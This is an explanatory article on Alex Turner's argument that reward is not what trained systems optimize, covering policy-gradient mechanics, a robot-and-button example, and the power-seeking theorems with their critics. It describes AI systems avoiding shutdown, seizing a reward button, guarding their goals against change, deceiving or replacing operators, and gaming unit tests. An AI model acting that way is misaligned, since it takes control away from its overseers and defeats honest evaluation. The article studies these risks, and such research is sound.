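# Alex Turner's advice to reason about what training reinforces, not about optimal policies

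## What reward does in training, and the advice Turner draws from it

Alex Turner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their developers intend. Turner earlier proved theorems about optimal policies, the best possible ways of acting in a given environment, including when such policies tend to gain power. In 2022 Turner argued that alignment researchers were wrong to focus on optimal policies, because trained systems are not optimal and need not pursue the number that training uses as "reward". Turner advised asking which behaviours and internal computations training strengthens, and using the answer to predict how the system will behave. The advice bears on a familiar argument for AI risk, that a system trained on reward will seize control of whatever produces the reward once it is capable enough.

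### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. In each situation, called a state, the system takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the training process assigns a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually by giving each available action a probability. In modern systems the policy is a neural network. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next fragment of text as the action. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected total reward in its environment. This definition depends only on the environment and the reward, not on how anyone would find such a policy or whether a given training run ever would.

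Policy gradient methods make sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names three of them, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, as the algorithms that popularized this kind of training for language models. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest. One runs the current policy for an episode and records what it did. For each step t one adds up the rewards from that point on, usually counting later ones for less, to get the return G_t. Then one changes the network's parameters θ:

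θ ← θ + α · Σ_t G_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took in state s_t, and the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that state. The learning rate α sets the overall step size, and the return scales each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the procedure to supervised learning in which the labels are the actions the system happened to take, weighted by how well they turned out. Reward therefore multiplies a change to the network. It is not an input to the policy in this formula, and the update works whether or not the network represents reward.

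Scaling updates by raw returns makes them noisy. If every reward in a task is positive, every update makes the sampled action more likely, even if the action was bad, and good actions gain more only on average. This noise slows learning, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that a run may need a very large number of episodes as a result. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise. It leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and the baseline's contribution therefore cancels on average. The usual baseline is V(s), the current policy's expected return from state s. The difference, G_t − V(s_t), estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. Updates then make an action more likely if it beat that average and less likely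 if it did not.

### Turner's essay of 2022

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) starts from this mechanism. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Because this definition depends only on behavior, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

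The essay's main example is a person eating pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the process that traces reward back to the thoughts and decisions that led to it, then makes them more likely in similar situations. The diner was thinking about the friends, the shop around the corner and the slice on the plate, not about reward, so the bite does little to make the diner care about reward. If the diner had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened a thought about reward. Turner grants that this can lead to wireheading, the direct pursuit of the reward signal at the expense of whatever used to produce it.

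Turner then describes a robot that a person trains by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. While it works, the robot's network is presumably processing trash, cans and grips, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if trash is in the centre of view, grab it". Later the robot learns, correctly, that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since nothing in its history has strengthened decisions made in order to be updated. Some worry that thoughts about reward might arise early and take hold. Turner replied in 2022 that nobody expects a robot trained in a blue room to end up seeking blue walls. This comparison fits language models badly because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner conceded in 2025.

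Turner later narrowed the essay in two edits. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the general statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This wording allows that an update may build something new as well as strengthen what was already there. In September 2023 Turner added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not plan with a learned model of the environment. Turner never denied that one could build a reward maximizer on purpose, and the essay accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to plan for maximum reward, would wirehead.

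In December 2025 Turner separated three claims that the essay had conflated. The first is that reward is not the optimization target by definition, and the second is that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings. The third is a forecast that systems trained with reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal.

The point about definitions follows from the update rule. An algorithm that adjusts a network in the direction of higher reward has reward as its target in a plain sense, but nothing in the formula makes the resulting network aim at reward. Turner believes people still confuse the algorithm's target with the network's. In a comment under the essay, Turner describes a talk at an alignment workshop in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reinforcement learning as training reward maximizers. Another reader suggested that Bengio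 was describing what the training procedure searches for, while Turner was describing what the trained policy does. Turner replied that the talk had been about how trained policies behave outside the situations they were trained in.

Reward shaping is Turner's best example in support of the view that reward functions do not represent goals. Developers routinely give extra reward for intermediate steps, such as moving toward an object, because it speeds up learning, not because they value those steps for themselves. Such a reward function is closer to a training tool than to a statement of what anyone wants.

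The forecast about trained systems is another matter. No formula settles it, and it could turn out false while the other two claims stand.

### A robot, a bin and a button

The result of training can depend heavily on where it starts, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a robot can put trash in the bin for a reward of 1, idle for 0, or press a button for 10. Each episode is a single action. The policy is a softmax, which stores one number per action, called a logit, and gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The optimal policy always presses the button.

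For one-step problems of this kind, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the expected gradient for each logit as p(r − V), where p is the action's current probability, r is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. The table shows the resulting updates for two starting policies, in units of the learning rate.

| Action | Reward | Probability, button rare | Expected update | Probability, button common | Expected update |
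|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the trash | 1 | 0.6 | +0.2394 | 0.6 | −0.06 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.3999 | −0.2403 | 0.35 | −0.385 |
| Press the button | 10 | 0.0001 | +0.0009 | 0.05 | +0.445 |

When the button is rare, V is 0.601, and the expected push toward binning is about 255 times the push toward pressing, although pressing gives ten times the reward. The expected push is scaled by p, the action's probability, so an action that the policy almost never takes contributes almost nothing to the average update. In most runs it contributes nothing for a long time. The chance that a fixed policy never presses in 1,000 episodes is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90%. Under plain REINFORCE the chance is slightly higher, because idling gives zero reward and leaves the policy unchanged, while binning makes pressing even less likely.

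In the remaining runs, the outcome depends on the learning rate. With a baseline of V, one accidental press raises the button's logit by about 9.4 times the learning rate. That lifts the button's probability from 0.01% to about 0.04% at a learning rate of 0.1, and to about 99% at a learning rate of 1. PPO dampens such jumps. As Kevin Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its objective stops rising once a successful action has become more likely by a set proportion, which keeps each new policy close to the last.

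If the button instead starts at a probability of 0.05 and idling at 0.35, V rises to 1.1. Binning, with its reward of 1, is now worse than average, so the expected update discourages it and strongly favours the button. The robot's three actions and their rewards are the same as before, and only its starting probabilities have changed.

The policy consists of three numbers, and when the third one grows, training has reinforced the act of pressing. Neither half of the example contains a motive. Testing whether a more complex robot had become a reward optimizer in Turner's sense would require separating pressing from reward, for instance by disconnecting the button and putting a new source of reward elsewhere. A robot with a pressing habit would keep pressing the disconnected button, while a reward optimizer would go to the new source once it knew of the change.

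### Why convergence theorems do not settle the matter

Some theorems in reinforcement learning show that certain algorithms, under certain conditions, converge to an optimal policy. If they applied, the robot would end up at the button no matter how rarely it pressed it at first. Turner replied in 2022 that they do not apply to real agents "even in spirit". He illustrates this with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each state can lead to and spreads those values backwards between states. If a drug on the other side of the world would be hugely rewarding, its value eventually spreads to where you are standing, and the resulting policy sends you to get it. People do not live like this, because they never try most of what they could do, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

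The literature on softmax policy gradients gives this reply a good deal of support. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, the shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. For problems with many states, their proof assumes "sufficient exploration", meaning that training starts in every state with some positive probability. They also show that without this condition the method can settle on a suboptimal policy in some problems. Even when convergence is certain, large constants can make it slow. In one of their examples, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy drifts toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

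The robot with the rare button behaves the same way. With exact expected updates and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of pressing the button initially falls about fortyfold, to about 2.5 in a million, while binning replaces idling. Pressing becomes the dominant action only after roughly half a million updates.

Convergence can be far slower in longer tasks. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates grows faster than exponentially with the effective horizon (how far ahead rewards still count). They allowed exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and a uniform spread of starting states, so poor initial exploration does not explain the slowness. The states form a chain in which delays compound, because the time needed to learn the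 best action in a state is at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places before it. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) derives a convergence rate for one-step problems, with the same caveat about exponential time. The rate also depends on choosing learning rates from quantities unknown in advance, such as the true gap between the actions' average rewards.

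These are worst cases, and Li and colleagues built theirs to be hard. They also note that natural policy gradient methods, the family behind PPO, avoid the blow-up when gradients are exact. That advantage shrinks when a method learns from samples, as all real training does, because the faster methods can then commit to an inferior action and never try the others enough to correct the mistake. Jincheng Mei and a partly different group proved in *Small steps no more* (2025) that plain softmax policy gradient does not have this defect in one-step problems. Even when learning from samples, it converges to the best action with probability 1, at any constant learning rate and without an exploration bonus. The proof assumes only that no two actions have the same average reward.

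That theorem covers the robot, which eventually presses the button if given unlimited episodes, so "even in spirit" was too strong. How long this takes is less certain. The same group ran a four-action problem ten times at each of several learning rates, for a million steps per run. Every run converged quickly at rates of 1 and 10. One of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still far from the optimum at the end, as were three of the ten at 1,000. Their proof does not extend to tasks with many steps, where one bad action can also end the run for good.

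So the theorems show which way training pushes the system if it keeps sampling the action and training never stops. To apply them to an actual run, one has to know how often the system takes that action, which is an empirical question. Even full convergence would not reveal a motive, since a robot that always pressed out of habit would also be following an optimal policy.

### The argument from selection

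A second argument for the same conclusion leaves out the details of the algorithm. Developers keep the networks that score well and change the ones that do not. According to this argument, they are selecting for reward, so they will eventually get systems that optimize it.

Turner objects that the same inference would give a false conclusion about evolution. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of one's genes in later generations, but it produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for X therefore does not always produce something that optimizes X. Turner grants that reinforcement learning might still produce reward optimizers, but he says the argument from selection is too weak to establish that it does.

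The more specific reply is that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that care about reward, about reaching the goal, or about reaching red objects all score the same, so selection does not favor the reward optimizer over the others.

This is right only as far as the correlation holds. In the robot example with the common button, binning and reward diverge during training, and the updates then disfavour binning. A robot devoted to clean floors would do poorly there, but a robot fixated on that particular button would do as well as one that wanted reward. The same holds when a programming task rewards passing unit tests and the model can hardcode the answers. Training then favours whatever makes the tests pass. Hardcoding the answers is specification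 gaming, which means scoring well by an unintended solution, and a model can do it without caring about reward. Selection can remove motives that reduce reward in training, but it cannot choose among motives that led to the same actions there.

Broad training is a harder problem for Turner's reply, because the more varied the tasks, the fewer things accompany reward in all of them. Turner concedes that if a system is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while skills specific to one task are strengthened only by that task. He answers that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do each rewarded activity as for agents that pursue reward. Both kinds of agent would indeed score equally well, but that leaves open which kind a network learns more easily.

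Turner also argues that an agent that can think ahead would avoid having its goals changed. A robot that already cares about putting trash away would foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that less trash would then get put away, so it wouldn't press it. Turner expects this reasoning to hold for most goals, as a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, in this case keeping their present goals. The argument offers limited comfort. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. Pope classes that as power-seeking, not reward-seeking, but either way the person who held the button would lose control of it. The argument also assumes an agent that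 plans around its own future training, and whether training produces such agents is a separate dispute.

### The advice

In the essay's conclusions, Turner advises readers to "mechanistically model RL agents as executing behaviors downstream of past reinforcement", and to do this "in addition to" thinking about which policies training selects for. Selection arguments remain useful, mostly for generating possible failures whose mechanism one can then check. Readers who take the essay to mean that high reward explains nothing about a trained system go further than Turner does.

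In the robot example, the button gives ten times as much reward as the bin, so selection reasoning points to a possible failure in which the robot learns to press it. The next step is to ask how training would produce that failure. How often does the robot press the button during training, if at all? How large an update follows a press? What was the network computing just before, and in what other situations would the same computation be active? If the robot presses the button once in 10,000 episodes, keeping it out of reach early on may be enough, and Turner suggests doing so until the AI can model what pressing would do to it. If the robot presses it once in twenty, the failure is already under way and the reward needs fixing.

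Turner also concluded that any argument that assumes agents optimize reward is suspect until it has independent support. Turner advised researchers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe for an AI to maximize, since training will probably not produce a maximizer of the stated objective, and to work instead on how to "grow good cognition" inside the network. This last recommendation goes well beyond the arguments for it. A flawed reward function does harm even if no system ever wants reward, because it determines which acts get reinforced, as the common button does. Turner agrees that the choice of reward matters, but treats reward as a schedule of reinforcement rather than a description of the goal.

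The advice is also harder to follow than it sounds, because predicting an update requires knowing which concepts are active when the reward arrives. Turner expects updates to build on concepts the network already has. For example, an agent that has learned to run from wolves, and is then frightened by a bear, may come to run from large furry animals in general. Turner guesses at the active concepts with English phrases like "grab the trash", but admits that the changes a gradient makes may not translate into human concepts at all. Anyone can count how often a robot presses a button, but a forecast of its motives depends on what its network was computing at the time, which is much harder to establish.

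## The power-seeking theorems and Turner's second thoughts

Before 2022, Turner spent years on the kind of reasoning that the essay criticizes. In 2019, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Turner set out to prove a version of instrumental convergence. The informal argument for it is that a dead agent can achieve almost no goal. The main result was *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which NeurIPS published in revised form in 2021. Its theorems are correct, but Turner and others now disagree about what they imply for trained systems.

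### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they let each possible reward function stand for one goal:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and R is one function drawn from it. V\*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy for R would collect from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state's power is therefore how well an agent could do from there if it acted optimally for each goal, averaged over many goals.

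In Turner's standard illustration, an agent can go to candy, chocolate or a hug. It then stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. Each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The expected maximum of n such numbers is n/(n + 1), so an optimal agent with three options averages 3/4 per step, compared with 1/2 for an agent with one option.

Now suppose the agent can take the candy at once or move to a waiting state, from which it can go on to chocolate or a hug. The waiting state has a power of 2/3, since two options remain, and the candy state has a power of 1/2. Waiting is optimal when

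(1 − γ) · R(wait) + γ · max(R(chocolate), R(hug)) > R(candy).

Because the candy's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this equals the expected value of the left-hand side, which is 1/2 + γ/6. Waiting is therefore optimal for half of all reward functions if only the next step matters. The share rises to two thirds if the distant future dominates, because two of the three final states lie beyond the waiting state.

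An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In a counterexample from the paper, one road leads to three final states, and a more direct road leads to two of the same three. The first road has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the direct road reaches the two shared states sooner.

### What the 2021 paper proves

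Early versions of the theorems assumed, like the candy example, that every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution. The published version drops this assumption and considers, for any reward function, every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the three treats are worth 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign these values. The candy gets the 10 in two of them, and a treat beyond the waiting state gets it in the other four. The paper's claim that "most" reward functions favour an action refers to this kind of count.

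One theorem covers an agent choosing between two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If one part contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other, then at least as many rearrangements of the reward function make the larger part optimal as make the smaller part optimal. This holds at every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. Another theorem has looser conditions and covers agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has more places to stay. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions it is optimal to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding a nearby ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

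The proofs assume finitely many states, an agent that observes everything relevant, and an optimal policy. They also count every rearrangement equally, although the paper notes that some are more likely than others because designers try to choose good reward functions. The paper's best-known suggestion, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, is a conjecture. The conclusion states that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

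### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Suppose every setting that leads to death has n different rearrangements that lead to survival, with no rearrangement counted for more than one setting. The procedure is then retargetable from death to survival, and at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

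The proof is a counting argument, and it applies even to procedures with very little intelligence. One example in the paper is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death on a 1 and survival otherwise. The proof also covers a simple learner that tries out actions and settles on the one that seems best. It does not cover a rule that always chooses death, because changing that rule's setting never affects what it does.

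For a trained system, the procedure is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The theorem therefore assumes that a different reward function would have produced suitably different behaviour. This assumption can fail, as it does for the trash robot that rarely presses its button. With a modest learning rate and 1,000 episodes, training usually produces a robot that bins trash, and it still does if the developers swap the rewards for binning trash and pressing the button. If they instead swap the rewards for binning and idling, they get a robot that idles. This training process is retargetable between binning and idling, both of which the robot tries often, but not toward pressing the button.

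Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point about Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which players collect items from many rooms. An older algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so rewards for items elsewhere cannot affect it. An algorithm that explores further will stay for the key in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword elsewhere, and will leave if the developers swap the two values. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will be more retargetable and hence more inclined to seek power. To extend the argument to real AI systems, they explicitly speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent. A footnote repeats the caution from Turner's 2022 essay.

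The predictions also depend on what the goals are about. Suppose four of the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge are fatal. If an agent's goals concern the moves themselves, the theorem implies that it dies under most settings, because most moves are fatal. If its goals concern the situation a thousand steps later, it survives under most settings, because the safe move leads to far more situations. The mathematics does not determine which kind of goal a network will learn.

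### The exchange with Richard Ngo

In an online exchange around 2020, while Turner was still developing the theory, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Ngo pointed out that the optimal policy for human reproductive fitness would probably involve being born with vast amounts of knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied that optimal agents are a relaxed problem, a simplified case to solve before the realistic one. Turner also appealed to convergence theorems but conceded that they cover algorithms nobody uses for serious tasks, and later dismissed the theorems in the 2022 essay.

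Ngo answered that simplified models can mislead as well as help. He argued that an optimal policy in a table of states is a "cheat sheet" rather than a skill, and that the two look alike only in very simple cases. Turner tried to connect the two by arguing that even people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, so a superintelligent system would see it too. Ngo replied that this argument is about the goals an agent has learned, which may look nothing like a random reward function. For example, neural networks might easily learn to follow rules but struggle to learn to plan toward outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without seeking power.

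I think Ngo's last reply was the most damaging, because it would apply even if training always found policies with very high reward. Turner agreed at the time that it mattered, but remained "highly skeptical" that the theory made anyone's reasoning worse. In a note added to the exchange later, Turner admitted to being "very wrong to disagree" and said that not listening was a serious error that had made the work much less impactful. Turner still held that the theorems have interesting implications for internal utility functions over an agent's own planning concepts, though not for optimal policies for a reward function.

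On this reading, the theorems apply to a network that predicts the outcomes of its plans and ranks those outcomes by a learned goal. One would then count the goals such a network might have learned, treating outcomes as different only if the network distinguishes them. This keeps the mathematics relevant, but someone still has to show that training produces such networks and that their goals vary enough for the count to be informative.

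By October 2024 Turner felt conflicted about the papers. Turner was proud of the 281 theorems in the thesis, but wrote that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal. Turner also admitted to sometimes fantasizing about retracting the 2021 paper, out of worry that it misleads people into thinking optimal policies are "practically relevant for forecasting power-seeking behavior from RL ...". Turner's online introduction to the theory, the source of the candy example, now opens with a warning that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of AI.

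### Is convergence a fact about plans?

In 2026 Turner challenged a version of instrumental convergence that doesn't refer to reward. The writer Zack M. Davis had called convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". In 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had described a similar idea, in which a plan is picked at random, with some weighting by length, from all the plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. If so, the danger comes from the task rather than the AI's character.

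Turner objects that Bensinger's claim is about what most successful plans involve, whereas instrumental convergence is about what most goals favour. Turner argues that both depend on the AI's "psychology", meaning anything that affects how it chooses its next action. Drawing plans at random, weighted by length, assumes a particular way of choosing them, and an AI averse to lying would draw from a different distribution.

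The world does determine which plans are available and what tradeoffs they involve. Suppose the plan most likely to succeed is dangerous and the best safe plan is less likely to succeed. The difference in their chances of success is the alignment tax. The size of this tax depends on the world, but whether an AI accepts it by choosing the safe plan depends on how that AI selects plans. Turner makes an exception for tasks that cannot be done safely at all. Turner also allows a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success would by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans.

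The best reply under the post compares the problem to two containers of gas connected by a door. Someone who slides the door shut won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, and the obvious explanation is that very few arrangements of particles are that uneven. In principle, a device could beat those odds by tracking every particle and moving the door fast enough, but the explanation still holds for an ordinary person closing an ordinary door. In the same way, the number of dangerous plans might explain why a real project goes wrong, even though some conceivable AI would avoid them all. Turner answered that the space of plans would still not be the problem on its own, apart from how someone selects plans from it.

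The reply shows that Turner's argument is less decisive than it first appears. Even if an outcome depends on psychology in principle, realistic differences in psychology may not change it. But the gas example works because an ordinary door's movement doesn't depend on where the particles are, whereas training responds to what a system does. A model that learned from human writing also doesn't generate plans the way a random program generator would. How well training can steer a system away from dangerous plans is an empirical question, and the reply leaves open whether the analogy holds.

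### From optimal policies to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the theorems. They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. They consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin always sits at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin after training, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

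Suppose such an agent faces a choice about shutdown in a situation it never met in training. The values its goal assigns to unfamiliar states made no difference during training, so the goal remains compatible however they are rearranged. Suppose also that the agent can reach n states that allow repeated visits, and that it gives enough weight to the future. A goal that favours shutdown must then assign the shutdown state a higher value than each of those n states. Swapping the shutdown state's value with that of any of the n states yields a goal that favours staying on, since the agent could then collect the high value repeatedly. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

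To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a compatible goal uniformly at random. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with non-negative rewards and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it saw in training. The random choice matters most, because it means that we can't use the values an agent learned in familiar situations to predict how it values new ones. In CoinRun, however, the agent carried over its habit of heading for the end of the level, which suggests that even mistaken generalization isn't random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that the result replaces an idealization about optimality with one about compatibility with training.

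### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such counts about what real agents would do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) revises a critique first circulated as *What power seeking theorems do not show*. It distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In Thorstad's example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. An argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim, and the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown. This seems right to me as a criticism of the 2021 paper's conjecture about resources, though the theorems themselves never extended that far.

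A thought experiment called Dreamland is a bigger problem for the theorems. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can wander through but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps agents really would enter, and then the danger has an easy fix. But a sophisticated agent might regard all the sheep as much the same and stay out, which would mean that the number of states on each side was never a good guide to its choice. I find the second answer more plausible. It also fits Turner's later reading of the theorems, according to which states should count as different only when the difference matters to the agent's own goals.

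Thorstad also asks why rearranged goals should matter at all, since an agent acts on the goals it has. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could logically have had the opposite values, but it doesn't follow that they came close to robbing her. The answer depends on how reliably training produces decent values. Thorstad assumes that a highly intelligent system with reasonable, though imperfect, training would learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity, and supports this with a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. That is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when carrying out a task. Thorstad is assuming that training largely settles an agent's values in new situations, while Krakovna and Kramar assume that it leaves them wide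 open.

### What survives

A narrower claim survives these objections. If a system chooses plans by comparing their predicted outcomes, and its goals could about as easily have favoured any one outcome as any other, it will tend to prefer having more options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a general version of this claim against an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. Tarsney drops the reward functions and special environments, and allows an agent to assign any values to final outcomes. The agent must still maximize expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by treating every reassignment of values among the outcomes as equally likely.

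Under several definitions, power is then useful for most goals. But Tarsney also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. One option may be better for some goals and another for others, with neither giving more power overall. In that case, the theory doesn't predict which one an agent will choose. The theory is more informative about an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Even then, the prediction initially assumes no knowledge of the agent's goals, and information from training may change it. Tarsney is unsure whether developers will find it hard to train away the tendency to seek power.

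## The case for reasoning about optimizers

Tarsney's results cover agents that compare the predicted outcomes of their plans. Many alignment researchers expect capable AI systems to become agents of this kind regardless of how developers train them. They therefore reason about optimizers, systems that choose actions or plans by how well the predicted outcomes score on some goal. If they are right, the history of reinforcement matters less than Turner thinks, because very different histories would lead to the same kind of agent.

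### Ideal agents

MIRI spent years on the theory of ideal agents. One of its exercises was the diamond maximization problem, which asks for an AI that would reliably produce as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explained in 2022 that a solution would have taught researchers something about how to aim a mind at any target.

A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) listed reasons for studying optimal agents in a comment under one of Turner's posts. The main reason the commenter heard from MIRI was that people who can't reason even about optimal agents must be deeply confused and should fix that first. Optimal policies are also often easier to reason about than the imperfect ones that training produces. Some researchers also expected powerful future AI to resemble an optimal agent more than it resembled the weak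 networks of the time. This was a reasonable guess in the mid-2010s, when the most celebrated systems, such as DQN and AlphaGo, contained a component that looked for the action with the highest learned score. Developers of leading language models use policy gradients instead, and the commenter thinks the argument has steadily weakened since GPT-2.

The commenter agrees with Turner that many people slid from "optimized for X" to "optimal for X" without noticing. The robot that learned to bin trash was optimized for a reward function, but the optimal policy for that function presses the button. But the commenter denies that people made this mistake because they had never looked at the update rule. People in the field had described policy gradients as giving more weight to rewarded behaviour since at least 2016. The commenter also warns of the opposite mistake, concluding from the formula's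 simplicity that it could never produce a system that plans.

Turner replied in 2022 that assuming unlimited computing power misleads researchers into imagining a mind that scores every possible plan and takes the best one, a design Turner considers close to impossible to align. Turner compared the problem to computer vision, where "use deep learning" turned out to be good advice even though nobody could write the necessary features by hand. The comparison makes Turner's position look somewhat stronger than it is, because anyone can check a vision model against labelled images, but no test set shows what goals a system will have once it is far more capable.

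Turner makes a harsher complaint in a 2024 memo on the website TurnTrout. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. He expected such systems to wirehead as they became more intelligent, and concluded that the method looked unpromising. Turner calls this nonsense, and notes that reinforcement learning has since become one of the best tools for making language models behave as intended. He also blames the idea for thousands of hours of misdirected work on the power-seeking theorems. One critic answered that Bostrom had other algorithms in mind, such as a backgammon program that improves its evaluation of positions. That explains the passage but doesn't justify it, because Bostrom extended the conclusion to any reinforcement learner with a sophisticated enough model of the world.

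The memo's claim is narrower than its tone suggests. Turner excludes from it systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and worries about people turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects. Turner also gives the strongest argument for reward maximization, which is that human brains learn by reinforcement and people often care to some degree about something close to their own reward.

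### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

Turner made a similar criticism of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. In an early 2023 review on TurnTrout, Turner wrote that Yudkowsky "does not deeply understand" that reward is not the optimization target.

The list doesn't support this. In item 16 Yudkowsky writes that training hard on an exact loss function (the score that training is meant to lower) does not create an AI that represents that function and keeps pursuing it in new environments. His evidence is human evolution, which is also Turner's example against the argument from selection. Items 18 and 19 provoked Turner. In item 18 Yudkowsky argues that even an AI that did learn to want high reward would kill its operators, because deceiving or replacing them is another way to get high reward. This claim is conditional, and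 Turner agrees that nobody should want such an AI.

Turner has a better case against item 19, where Yudkowsky writes that current methods, insofar as they work at all, can on paper only align an AI to functions of its sense data and reward. Turner replies that we don't know how to make an AI care about those things either. Turner sees a loss function as a chisel that shapes how a network thinks, and considers it a type error to ask whether the function matches human values. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that a loss function capturing exactly what we want would make alignment easier, though still not easy. Both points can hold, since correcting the reward in the robot example with the common button prevents the failure whether or not anyone regards the reward as a statement of the goal.

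Turner and Yudkowsky agree that training does not simply install its own target in the AI. Turner concludes that researchers should work out what training does install. In his next item, number 17, Yudkowsky argues that nobody has a general method for putting a particular property inside a system or verifying that it is there. They also disagree about the evidence from evolution, which Turner considers a loose analogy. He prefers to study how the brain's reward circuitry gives rise to a person's values, a process that has happened billions of times and is closer to how developers train networks.

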